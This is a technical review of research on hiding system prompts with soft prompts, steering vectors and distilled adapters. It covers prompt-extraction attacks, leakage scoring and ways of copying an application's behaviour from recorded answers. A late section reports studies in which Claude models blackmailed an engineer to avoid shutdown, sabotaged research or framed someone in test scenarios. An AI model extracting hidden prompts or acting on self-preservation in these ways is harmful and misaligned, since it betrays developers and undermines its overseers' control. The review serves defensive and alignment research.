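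Soft prompts did very well on secrecy, with an average PLS of 1.14 on Llama 2 7B and 1.12 on Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Four defences that add protective wording to a text prompt scored between 5.37 and 7.09 on the same models. Pape and colleagues' result therefore probably did not depend only on their strict matching rules.

However, the applications worked much less well with soft prompts. Their usefulness score (RUS) was 4.34 on Llama 2 and 5.34 on Llama 3.1, while the four text defences scored between 7.11 and 7.63. A second 1 to 10 score, which compares the answers with those of the undefended application, was also lower, at 4.49 and 5.16, against 6.59 to 7.27 for the text defences.

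The loss of usefulness makes the secrecy result harder to interpret, because a soft prompt can't leak an instruction it failed to learn. If training preserved the role of a cooking assistant but lost the rule about other topics, an attacker would recover less of the original prompt, and the PLS would improve. Some of the low score may therefore come from instructions that were lost rather than hidden. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure leaks only for instructions that the model demonstrably follows when given the soft prompt.

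Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to the limited set of examples. The soft prompt is trained on the model's answers to particular messages, without the rule behind those answers. If the cooking assistant's training set contains only recipe questions, it includes no refusals, so a soft prompt could fit it perfectly and still answer questions about chess.

Rules that rarely apply are the hardest to capture. Suppose a rule affects one in every 1,000 user messages and the developer picks 640 messages at random. The chance that none of them triggers the rule is 0.999^640, or about 53%. Because the developer knows the original prompt, they can add messages that trigger each rule. This is manageable for a few separate rules but harder for a long prompt whose rules interact.

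The two studies' results are therefore compatible. A pirate accent affects almost every answer, so a soft prompt for it can be trained on nearly any set of messages and checked with ordinary questions. The prompts in the independent test described more complicated tasks. Larger models might lose less, because Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts worked better with larger versions of T5, but both obfuscation studies used models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

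### Adding concealment to the objective

The loss in prompt obfuscation measures only whether the answers match. The secrecy comes from the random starting point and the difficulty of turning vectors back into words. Pape and colleagues concede that their method doesn't guarantee a prompt free of meaningful information. They also found that attackers who have the vectors could recover some fragments.

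*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original prompt with a trained substitute, or proxy, that should perform the same task. The method is also designed to make any prompt that an attacker extracts from the proxy useless for reproducing the task. The extracted text may look like a real prompt, but it shouldn't help a competitor build the same application.

They tested 264 pairs of a model and a system prompt, and their method protected 250 (94.7%) from extraction attacks. The next-best defence protected 42.8%. Their measures cover similarity of meaning as well as exact and approximate wording, which addresses the main weakness of Pape and colleagues' black-box test. The 94.7% can't be compared directly with an average PLS, because it is the share of prompts protected, while an average PLS is the mean rating of individual outputs.

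Neither method stops an attacker from inferring the prompt from ordinary answers. If anything, this should be easier when the method preserves the prompt's behaviour better. Pape and colleagues didn't test this attack.

### Stealing, moving and editing a soft prompt

A stolen text prompt works, at least roughly, on any capable model, because each model converts the words into vectors with its own embedding table. A soft prompt consists of coordinates in one model's embedding space, and Pape and colleagues argue that this makes it very hard to use with any other model.

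A soft prompt can't be moved between models whose embeddings have different lengths, and matching lengths aren't enough to make it work. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both use 4,096 numbers per embedding, but Meta trained their embedding tables separately, so the same 4,096 numbers can represent quite different things in each model.

A soft prompt protects the developer less if the application runs on a model that anyone can download. Users never receive the vectors, so a thief would need access to the server to steal them. The thief could then load them into the same model and have a working copy without understanding the original prompt, but would have trouble changing it.

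A competitor may not need to steal a prompt, because the obfuscation procedure trains on recorded answers, and anyone who can use an application can record its answers. The competitor could then use those answers to train a soft prompt for their own model. They usually couldn't compute the KL term, which requires the probabilities of all possible tokens, but they could still use cross-entropy, which requires only the text.

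A soft prompt's dependence on one model also makes more work for the developer. When a provider retires a model, the developer can paste a text prompt into its successor and start testing, but to replace a soft prompt they have to return to the original text, record new answers from the new model and train again.

Changing an instruction in a soft prompt means training it again. In a text prompt, a developer can change "Keep answers short" to "Keep answers under 100 words" by typing a few words. No single vector in a soft prompt stands for that sentence, because training adjusted all the vectors together to reproduce the behaviour. The developer has to edit the original text, record new answers, repeat the optimisation and check that the other instructions still work. They therefore need to keep the readable prompt somewhere, even if the running application no longer uses it.

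Some parts of a prompt change too often to be trained into a soft prompt. Today's date, the customer's name and the list of available tools may differ between conversations. A developer can leave them as text beside the soft prompt, but users can then extract them, as happened with the dates in the pirate example.

The expense of training has also limited the evidence. Li and colleagues, who tested attacks on long commercial prompts, mention prompt obfuscation as an advanced defence, but they considered defences that need training too expensive and tested an added instruction instead. Developers have the most reason to protect long prompts full of tools and exceptions, and a soft prompt that replaces one of these also has the most to learn from its examples.

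## Can a steering vector do the work of a text prompt?

A soft prompt, like text, occupies positions in the input and influences the answer through attention. A steering vector occupies no positions. The server adds it directly to the activations while the model is running, usually at a single layer. This can easily change an answer, but it is less clear how much of a system prompt one vector can encode and what else the vector changes.

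### Building a vector from averages

The simplest way to make a steering vector is called difference in means. A developer runs the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

To steer the model, the server replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where the steering factor α sets the strength.

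Suppose activations have only two numbers and a developer wants pirate speech. Two pirate answers give activations of (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average to (6, 3). Two plain answers give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The steering vector is the pirate average minus the plain average, (4, 1).

Now the model is answering a new question, and the activation at one token is (2, 4). With α = 1, the server changes it to (6, 5), so its first number matches the pirate average. With α = 3, it becomes (14, 7), far outside the range of the examples. The later layers may never have received such values in training, which is one plausible reason strong steering damages answers.

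Subtracting the averages cancels what the two groups of texts have in common, such as being in English, but keeps every difference. If the first number tracks pirate speech and the second tracks the length of the answer, this vector will also make answers longer, because the pirate examples were longer. In a real model, a trait is usually spread over many numbers, but the same mixing can occur.

### Training a vector

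The difference-in-means method doesn't involve checking whether adding the vector produces the behaviour. To make sure it does, a developer can train the vector to make a set of example answers more likely, much as they would train a soft prompt.

Preference training uses two answers to each question, a preferred one that shows the behaviour and a rejected one that doesn't. It adjusts the vector to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, which concentrates training on the differences between them.

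*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called RePS, which trains one vector for two uses. Adding the vector should make the model favour the answer with the behaviour, and removing its direction from the activations should make the model favour the ordinary answer. An older method, BiPO, compares each answer's probability with the probability the unsteered model gives it. The RePS team suspects that this comparison limits the vector's effect when the desired behaviour is very unusual, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

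### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, using two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they had 72 example answers that expressed it and 72 that didn't. They then gave the steered model ordinary instructions and had GPT-4o-mini rate each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: how well it expressed the concept (c), how relevant it was to the instruction (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

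score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a vector can't score well by producing answers that are full of the concept but don't address the question.

Prompting scored highest in AxBench, averaging 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best trained vector and 0.239 for difference in means. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into thousands of candidate concepts without labelled examples, scored 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute that last figure in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled examples to choose among the candidates and came close to AxBench's score for LoRA adapters, though that score was still below prompting's.

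Later methods closed much of the gap. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B when the single-layer methods act at layer 20:

| Method | Where it acts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Input | 1.075 |
| BiPO | One layer | 0.217 |
| Difference in means | One layer | 0.322 |
| RePS | One layer | 0.892 |
| Prompt-only vector | One layer, a few input tokens | 0.905 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement | Every layer, strength varies by token | 1.120 |

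Prompting still outperformed RePS on larger models, scoring 1.547 to RePS's 1.269 on Gemma-3-27B. However, Wu and colleagues found that steering vectors were more robust than prompts when users tried to override the instruction.

The only method in the table to beat prompting imitates it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same answers with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations, token by token. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere, so they let the strength depend on the activation itself:

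h + α × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

The dot product h · w measures how far the activation points in a learned direction w, and b is a learned threshold. If the dot product falls below the threshold, the server does not steer that token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained v, w and b so that the steered activations matched those the prompt produced. Their best version does this at every layer, so it is a set of vectors and switches rather than a single vector.

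They also tested three personality traits: evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. At the same level of coherence, their method produced the traits more strongly than prompting did on all three models, although the lead was tiny on two of them (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7, out of 100). The method did worse than prompting on instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9% with steering alone. Some of the instructions include a detail such as the number of sections, which a vector trained for "use sections" doesn't specify. When the researchers left out such instructions, steering beat prompting on three of four models.

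The AxBench result for steering vectors also calls for some caution, because the vectors were trained on example answers from a more capable model, while the prompts were written from a description of the concept. A developer with good examples could put some of them in a prompt too.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, steered less instead. Their prompt-only vector changes the activations at just a few input tokens, typically the first two and the last two, and makes no changes while the model writes its answer. On 100 concepts with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vector scored 1.102 and a text prompt 1.060. But the text prompt did better on longer inputs, scoring 1.47 to the vector's 1.08 on arithmetic problems with about 1,000 tokens of input.

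Nearly all of these tests concern one simple behaviour at a time. A typical AxBench concept is "terms related to apple trees", and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans towards concepts tied to particular words. Unlike mentioning apple trees in every answer, answering questions about cooking and refusing all others requires the model to tell the two kinds of question apart. In a plain-language ICML summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the researchers note that their method targets single instructions and is "not yet a drop-in replacement for prompting".

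### What strong steering does to the rest of the answer

In AxBench, raising the steering factor made answers less relevant with every method. At the earlier layers, it eventually weakened the concept too. The developer therefore has to find a strength high enough to produce the behaviour but low enough to keep the answer useful.

Steering can severely damage a model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a short arithmetic test while steering it towards unrelated concepts. The model got 97.0% of the answers right without steering and 93.4% with a text prompt asking for the concept. Its score fell to about 79% with prompt-only vectors and about 7% with ordinary trained vectors, which act on every token. Arithmetic problems require a series of correct steps, and an ordinary vector interferes with each one.

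*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It compares 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models, using 15 measures that include knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. No method that steers activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. That overall comparison weights 11 side effects equally. Some vectors beat prompting on individual measures, so a developer who cares about only one or two of them might prefer steering.

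Some of their results for Gemma-2-2B show how the trade-off works. Each column gives a change on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with the unsteered model:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

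Answers produced with Prompt Steering Replacement expressed the concept most strongly, but they lost more than four times as much relevance as answers from a text prompt. Difference in means did worse than the text prompt in every column.

Vectors also transferred less well than the text prompt to other languages. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the text prompt kept all of its overall benefit on Gemma-2-2B. Prompt Steering Replacement kept 92%, and difference in means kept 46%. A developer who builds a vector from English examples would need to test it in every language users are likely to write in.

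### Fitting a whole system prompt into one vector

SysVec is a steering method designed to hide complete system prompts. In *You Can't Steal Nothing*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on five prompts of 261 to 996 tokens that had leaked from custom versions of ChatGPT. The prompts included a guide for Dungeons & Dragons players, a statistics tutor who talks as if to a small child, and a council of three Stoic philosophers.

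For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions that users might ask, and the researchers used 800 for training and 200 for testing. The model answered each training question twice. The answer it gave with the text prompt became the preferred answer, and the one it gave without the prompt became the rejected answer. The researchers then trained a single vector with a loss based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training models on pairs of answers:

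loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p_v(w) / p(w)) − ln(p_v(r) / p(r))])

Here w is the preferred answer and r is the rejected one. The model gives an answer the probability p_v with the vector and p without it, and neither calculation includes the text prompt. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts.

If the vector does nothing, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose training finds a vector that makes the preferred answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely and the rejected answer e (about 2.7) times less likely. The value in square brackets is then 2 + 1 = 3. If β is 0.5, the loss falls to −ln σ(1.5) = 0.20.

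The server adds the finished vector near the middle of each model's 32 layers, at layer 15 in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and at layer 13 in Mistral 7B. Training took about 27 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

On Llama 3 8B, the vector's usefulness score (RUS) was 7.32, close to the text prompt's 7.35 and well above the 3.49 without a prompt. LoRA adapters and soft prompts scored lower on the same test. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by less than 1% from the text prompt's. This is far better than the collapse in arithmetic that Bao and colleagues found, but MMLU is multiple-choice, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can still work through a long calculation.

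One published example suggests that a vector can hold surprisingly specific details. The Dungeons & Dragons prompt gives the assistant an invented name, Argvor, and the model with the vector used that name when answering a basic question about the game. It also mentioned the 2018 edition of the basic rules. One of the assistant's files is called DnD_BasicRules_2018.pdf, and the prompt forbids it to share file names. A user who asked that ordinary question would have learned part of the prompt without trying to extract it.

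Like prompt obfuscation with soft prompts, this training method can't teach the vector a rule that none of the training questions involve. GPT-4o generated the training and test questions together, so the test questions may not involve that rule either, and the RUS could be high even if the vector hasn't learned it.

### What a leakage score of 3 means

Cao and colleagues tried ten extraction attacks, some combining several techniques. The table shows the leakage score (PLS) for the attack that worked best on each undefended model. The text defences added a warning, an example of an attack to refuse, or marks around the user's message.

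| Model | Undefended | Best text defence | SysVec | SysVec's worst score in any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.14 | 6.30 | 1.32 | 3.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.43 | 7.61 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.44 | 7.00 | 3.68 | 3.73 |

SysVec clearly reduced leaks, while the text defences hardly helped. But SysVec often scored around 3, and the lowest possible score is 1. This could mean that the model still reveals part of its instructions, or that the judge gives about 3 points to almost any text on the right subject. To tell which, we would need the score of a guess written by someone who knows only what the application is for, which the paper doesn't report.

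Their other results suggest that much of the PLS of 3 is not real leakage. They also measured similarity to the prompt with Sentence-BERT, a program that compares the meaning of two texts and scores identical meaning as 1. In the attack that gave SysVec a PLS of 3.56 on Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.16. The simplest attack on the undefended model had nearly the same similarity, 0.17, but a PLS of 4.16. The judge therefore seems to give 3 or 4 points to texts that are barely related to the prompt by Sentence-BERT's measure.

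A LoRA adapter with limited training also suggests that those PLS points don't come mostly from leaked instructions. Its RUS was just 4.47, so it had learned the prompt's behaviour poorly and should have had fewer instructions to leak. But its average PLS was 2.90, almost the same as SysVec's 2.94.

The test prompts may also raise the score. All five begin with the same passage of about 90 words, which OpenAI's service adds to custom versions of ChatGPT, and only the assistant's name differs. Some attacks supply a guess at how the prompt begins, and an answer that merely repeats or continues this guess would resemble part of the real prompt.

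Some real leakage probably remains, because an answer in the voice of a Stoic philosopher reveals part of the prompt. The scores also varied widely around the 3.56 average, with a standard deviation of 1.69, so some answers probably scored 5 or more.

The researchers then forced Llama 2 and Mistral to start their answers as if they were about to recite the prompt. A model that can describe the instructions in its vector should be most likely to do so then, but SysVec's scores fell to between 1.32 and 2.30. The models may have made up prompts that were further from the real prompt than their ordinary answers were.

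### Copying the vector

A competitor who can copy the behaviour may not care about the words. Cao and colleagues tested whether the behaviour can be copied by a strong attacker, who knows which model the application uses and which layer the server adds the vector to. The attacker also sees the probability of every possible next token, which many services don't reveal.

This attacker sends 5,000 requests and records the probabilities. They then run the same model on their own computer and train a substitute vector to match the recorded probabilities as closely as possible. The researchers tried this on Llama 2 7B with their shortest prompt, which describes a video game character. The substitute vector's RUS was 6.89, compared with 7.80 for the original vector and 7.76 for the text prompt.

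The researchers also tried to turn the substitute vector back into words, using a 2023 inversion method by John Morris and colleagues. When used as prompts, the 20 resulting texts had an average RUS of only 3.35, about the same as Llama 3 8B scored with no prompt. The researchers attribute the low score mainly to the inversion method, which can't produce texts as long as their prompts, so a better method might raise it.

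Cao and colleagues conclude that such attacks can hardly recover a practically useful prompt. That is true of the text, but the substitute vector reproduced most of the original's effect on the model's behavior, which is what a competitor needs. SysVec therefore protected the prompt's wording much better than the behavior it produces. This test covered only one prompt and one model, and a longer prompt with more rules might be harder to copy.

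As with soft prompts, an attacker who sees only text could still train a copy on recorded answers. The attacker could use SysVec's method, with the application's answers as preferred and the plain model's as rejected. Cao and colleagues trained each original vector this way on just 800 questions. They did not test the method as an attack, but they accept that copying a model's behaviour can in theory defeat any defence that follows the prompt well.

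### Long conversations

A steering vector should stay effective in long conversations, because the server adds it with the same strength at every token, however much text has come before. Cao and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by putting earlier questions and answers in front of each test question. With SysVec, the RUS was still 7.74 after 15 rounds. With the text prompt, it approached 1 after about ten rounds, and after 15 every answer got the lowest possible score.

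The researchers attribute this to the model forgetting its system prompt, but a score of 1 is too low for that. A model can still answer the question without its role, and Llama 3 8B scored 3.49 with no prompt. They also report that Llama 2 repeated irrelevant content, which suggests it had stopped working properly.

The researchers' limit of 2,048 tokens might be responsible, but then SysVec would have gone over it too, and it kept working. They don't give the length of the conversations, but it can be roughly estimated. The five prompts average 482 tokens, which leaves 1,566 for everything else. To reach the limit in ten rounds, each question and answer together would need about 157 tokens, which is plausible. Fifteen rounds of that length come to about 2,350 tokens, which is over the limit even without a system prompt.

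The limit could still have affected the two methods differently if the software made room by deleting the oldest text. The text prompt would disappear first, while SysVec would lose only some early conversation. Losing the prompt would explain a fall to the level of a model without one, but not a fall to 1, so the limit may explain part of the collapse but not all of it. The researchers don't say how their software handled inputs that were too long.

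The result is weak evidence about text prompts in general, because it comes from a model released in 2023 and current models handle much longer conversations. SysVec's stability is more convincing, since it follows from how the method works.

### Editing a vector

As with a soft prompt, a developer who changes one sentence has to train the vector again. Cao and colleagues shortened this retraining by starting from the old vector. They removed about 20% of the Stoic prompt, trained a vector on the rest, and then retrained it for the full prompt, using answers given with the full prompt as the preferred examples and answers given with the shortened prompt as the rejected ones. Retraining took about 15 minutes on average, 46% less than starting from scratch. They tested only adding instructions. Removing or reversing a rule could be harder, because the old vector already pushes the model towards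 following it.

Retraining can also cancel out the computation a vector saves. A vector saves computation because the server no longer has to process a long prompt with every question. With the Stoic prompt, the average time per answer fell from 5.2 to 2.8 seconds, so the time saved made up for the training time after 716 questions. For the other prompts, this took between 848 and 3,207 questions. If a developer edits the prompt every day, a small application may never receive that many questions between edits.

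The developer can make urgent changes by adding instructions in ordinary text and keeping the vector for the rest. When the researchers added a request to answer in French, the model complied 91.0% of the time when steered by the vector and 92.5% of the time when given the full text prompt. But users may be able to extract the added text, as with text beside a soft prompt.

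## How are instructions trained into a model's weights?

A server has to supply a soft prompt or steering vector every time the model answers, but a fine-tuned instruction is part of the model's weights, so the input needs only the user's message. The usual way to move a written prompt into the weights is context distillation, which trains the model to answer without the prompt as it would with it.

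### Learning from a prompted copy

Context distillation uses two copies of a model: a teacher that receives the system prompt and the user's message, and a student that receives only the message. The developer records the teacher's answers to typical messages, runs the student on the same messages and answers, and adjusts the student's weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

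Pape and colleagues' prompt obfuscation works in nearly the same way, but it adjusts vectors at the input and leaves the weights alone. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, define the loss with the KL divergence:

loss = average of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

Here c is the system prompt, x is a message and y is the teacher's answer. The teacher has the original weights θ, and the student has the new weights θ′. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so the initial loss shows how much the prompt changes the model's answers. As with soft prompts, rules that the collected messages don't trigger have almost no effect on the loss.

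Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation to reduce the compute that prompting requires. Their prompt was fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many evaluations, but not all. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, showed that the method also works for abstract statements and step-by-step reasoning. Most of this early work used single questions and answers. According to *SkillCore* (2026), researchers have since extended the method to agents that use tools over many steps.

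### Training on the student's own answers

In ordinary distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher generated. Once deployed, the student has to continue its own text, and if it starts an answer badly, it has to continue from a kind of text that was not in its training. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore have the student generate the answers during training. The teacher, which has the prompt, then gives its probabilities for each next token of the student's text.

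They also reverse the KL divergence, so that it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Suppose a user asks the cooking assistant about chess. The teacher starts its answer with "Sorry" 50% of the time, "I" 49% and "Chess" 1%, and only "Chess" leads to a real answer, which would break the rule. One student gives these tokens probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another gives them 80%, 19% and 1%. The ordinary divergence is lower for the first student (0.18 against 0.23), even though it breaks the rule 20% of the time. The reversed divergence is lower for the second student (0.20 against 0.43), which varies its refusals less but breaks the rule only 1% of the time.

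Ye and colleagues tested the method on two system prompts that a program had already optimised, one for multiple-choice medical questions and one for classifying harmful content. They trained for 50 steps of 128 examples each. The table shows accuracy in percent on about 500 new questions per task.

| Task and model | No prompt | Text prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
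| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Both kinds of distillation clearly put something useful into the weights. The evidence that the on-policy version works better is weaker. It scored higher in five of the six comparisons, but with 500 questions each score has a standard error of about two points, so most of the individual gaps could be chance.

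The distilled models also outperformed the prompted ones, which is odd because a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would only match it. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar gain in their mathematics and game experiments to the extra questions that the student trains on, and training on medical questions could have the same effect here. The gain is useful to a company that wants a better medical assistant, but it also means that the student doesn't behave exactly as the prompted model did. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't show whether the student still follows the prompt's less common rules.

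The teacher can use a soft prompt instead of a text prompt. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) trains a soft prompt for each of several tasks, uses the model with each soft prompt as a teacher, and distils these teachers into one student. The developer then discards the soft prompts.

### What a LoRA adapter adds

Training can change all of a model's weights, or it can leave them alone and put the whole change into a LoRA adapter. When an activation h reaches an adapted matrix, the output becomes:

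Wh + B(Ah)

Each row of A measures how far the activation h points in one direction, and the matching column of B is a vector that the adapter adds in proportion to that measurement. For example, an adapter might have a single row, A = (1, −1), and a single column, B = (0.5, 2). If a chess question produces the activation (3, 1), Ah = 3 − 1 = 2, and the adapter adds (1, 4). If a cooking question produces (2, 2), Ah = 0, and the adapter adds nothing.

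An ordinary steering vector would add the same thing in both cases. An adapter can respond to the content of the message, which a rule such as "answer only questions about cooking" requires. With 64 pairs of matrices and eight rows in each A, it has 512 of these conditional additions. This flexibility doesn't guarantee a more faithful copy of a prompt. In Cao and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, LoRA adapters were less useful than a trained steering vector.

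The developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and load it when needed, or add BA to W permanently. The merged model runs as fast as the original and has no separate component that holds the instruction.

### Producing an adapter from a text in one pass

Ordinary distillation has to start again for every new prompt. As *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out, this is too slow for interactive use. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network, avoids the repeated training. Text-to-LoRA, from 2025, turns a description of a task into an adapter. Doc-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues developed at Sakana AI, does this for documents:

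1. The target model reads the document once, and the software records its activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, the hypernetwork uses attention to condense the activations into eight vectors, however long the document is.
3. It turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B.
4. The server adds the finished adapter to the model, which can then answer questions without the document.

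For a long document, the hypernetwork processes each section separately and stacks the resulting adapters. Training the hypernetwork minimises the same distillation loss, averaged over a very large collection of documents instead of one prompt. The compute-heavy optimisation therefore happens once, in advance.

Charakorn and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 2B on questions about short passages. They scored each method relative to the same model with the passage in its prompt. Doc-to-LoRA scored 0.866 and took about 0.09 seconds per passage. Ordinary distillation on 100 generated questions scored 0.650 and took more than ten minutes. Distillation on the test question itself scored 0.988, but a developer doesn't know in advance what users will ask.

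These results concern facts, but a system prompt consists largely of instructions. In an experiment closer to that case, the team put the question into the adapter and gave the model the passage as text. Recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the output, fell from 0.740 to 0.587. Precision, the share of the output's words that belonged to the correct answer, fell from 0.720 to 0.044. The model occasionally gave the correct answer but typically wrote far more than the question asked for. The hypernetwork was trained only to store information, so one trained on instructions might do much better. The researchers also suspect that their adapters make the model treat every question as being about the stored text, which would be a problem for an assistant that has to recognise questions outside its subject.

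The method now works on large models. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. When an adapter stored a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens given the true preceding text, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The hypernetwork learned to produce these adapters through training on reproducing documents, and *SHINE* (2026), a similar system, also uses a reconstruction task. Such training suits storing facts, but a developer who wants to hide a prompt's wording has good reason to avoid it.

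### Imitating answers or learning the rule

Context distillation trains a model on answers that follow a rule, but leaves the rule out of the training text. A developer can also train the model on documents that contain the rule, such as an invented article explaining that the assistant discusses only cooking. This could help with rules that rarely apply. For example, a developer who wants to distill a prompt's warning about wild mushrooms needs messages about mushrooms, but could instead write the warning into a document.

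In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained some models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should behave and why. They trained others on the same content rewritten as questions and answers. The document-trained models recalled the constitution better and invented less about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values, where behaviour matters more than recall. The researchers suggest that models are used to taking in facts from documents, because they learned most of what they know that way.

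A model can learn a rule without following it. After training on the documents, the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had partly learned the constitution as information about someone else. Similarly, a cooking website's assistant could learn that the site's assistant never discusses chess and still discuss it.

Even so, the documents changed behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested a model acting as an agent in a fictional company, where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the training texts were not aimed at blackmail. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

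### What carries over to new situations

The team also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on example answers, and the result depended heavily on what the answers contained. In three tests where the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved in 22% of cases before this training. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced this only to 15%.

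They then generated new answers with an extra system prompt, which included instructions to be open and respect rules, and removed that prompt before training. This is a form of context distillation, with bad answers filtered out. The best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The actions in the two sets of examples were equally good, but the answers written with the extra prompt more often explained the ethical reasons for them.

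A set of only 3 million tokens matched the rate of around 1% achieved with about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and it produced the best overall score on a broader automated audit. In the smaller set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, while in the test the model itself has to act. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

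Training a model on situations like those in a test can give it a misleadingly good score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in a blackmail test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training examples.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company seven months later, is less hopeful overall. It reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many weaker methods before finding their best ones. Their work also concerned broad ethical conduct, for which a model can learn general reasons. A rule such as "never mention delivery times" has no such reasons behind it, so explaining it may help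 less. A developer who distils a prompt should test the resulting model on messages very different from the training set, including long conversations and tasks that use tools.

### Side effects and corrections

Training for one purpose can change a model's other behaviour. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into a small Qwen model, ordinary distillation left it about 4 percentage points less accurate on medical questions than on-policy distillation, which roughly preserved the model's original accuracy. Keeping the teacher fixed also helped, giving 56.8% accuracy with the medical prompt, compared with 50.0% when the teacher changed along with the student.

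A distilled model can also become less accurate when the developer puts the original prompt back. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 combinations of model and task, covering system prompts, games and mathematics. In eight of them, restoring the prompt or hint clearly reduced accuracy, and the models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. This can happen because the distillation loss compares the teacher only with a student that has no prompt, so nothing controls how the student behaves when the prompt is present. Wang and colleagues added a second term to the loss that keeps the student's answers with the prompt close to its answers without it. This reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points over all 14.

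Developers also have to manage the adapters. A company with five applications would normally train and test five adapters, and repeat the work when it changes models, because an adapter fits the matrices of only one model. Each adapter takes only a few megabytes to store, but it needs a record of which prompt it came from and which tests it passed. Distilling several tasks into one student, as in *One Student, Many Teachers*, reduces the number of files, but a correction to one task could affect the others.

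Corrections are slow, as with soft prompts, because every edit requires retraining. Hypernetworks could remove most of the training time. *vSFT* (2026) notes that a developer can store and edit an adapter as text and convert it to weights only when needed. Its method uses this to update an agent's weights after spoken-style feedback from a supervisor. But the new adapter may also behave differently in ways unrelated to the edit, so the developer still has to test it.

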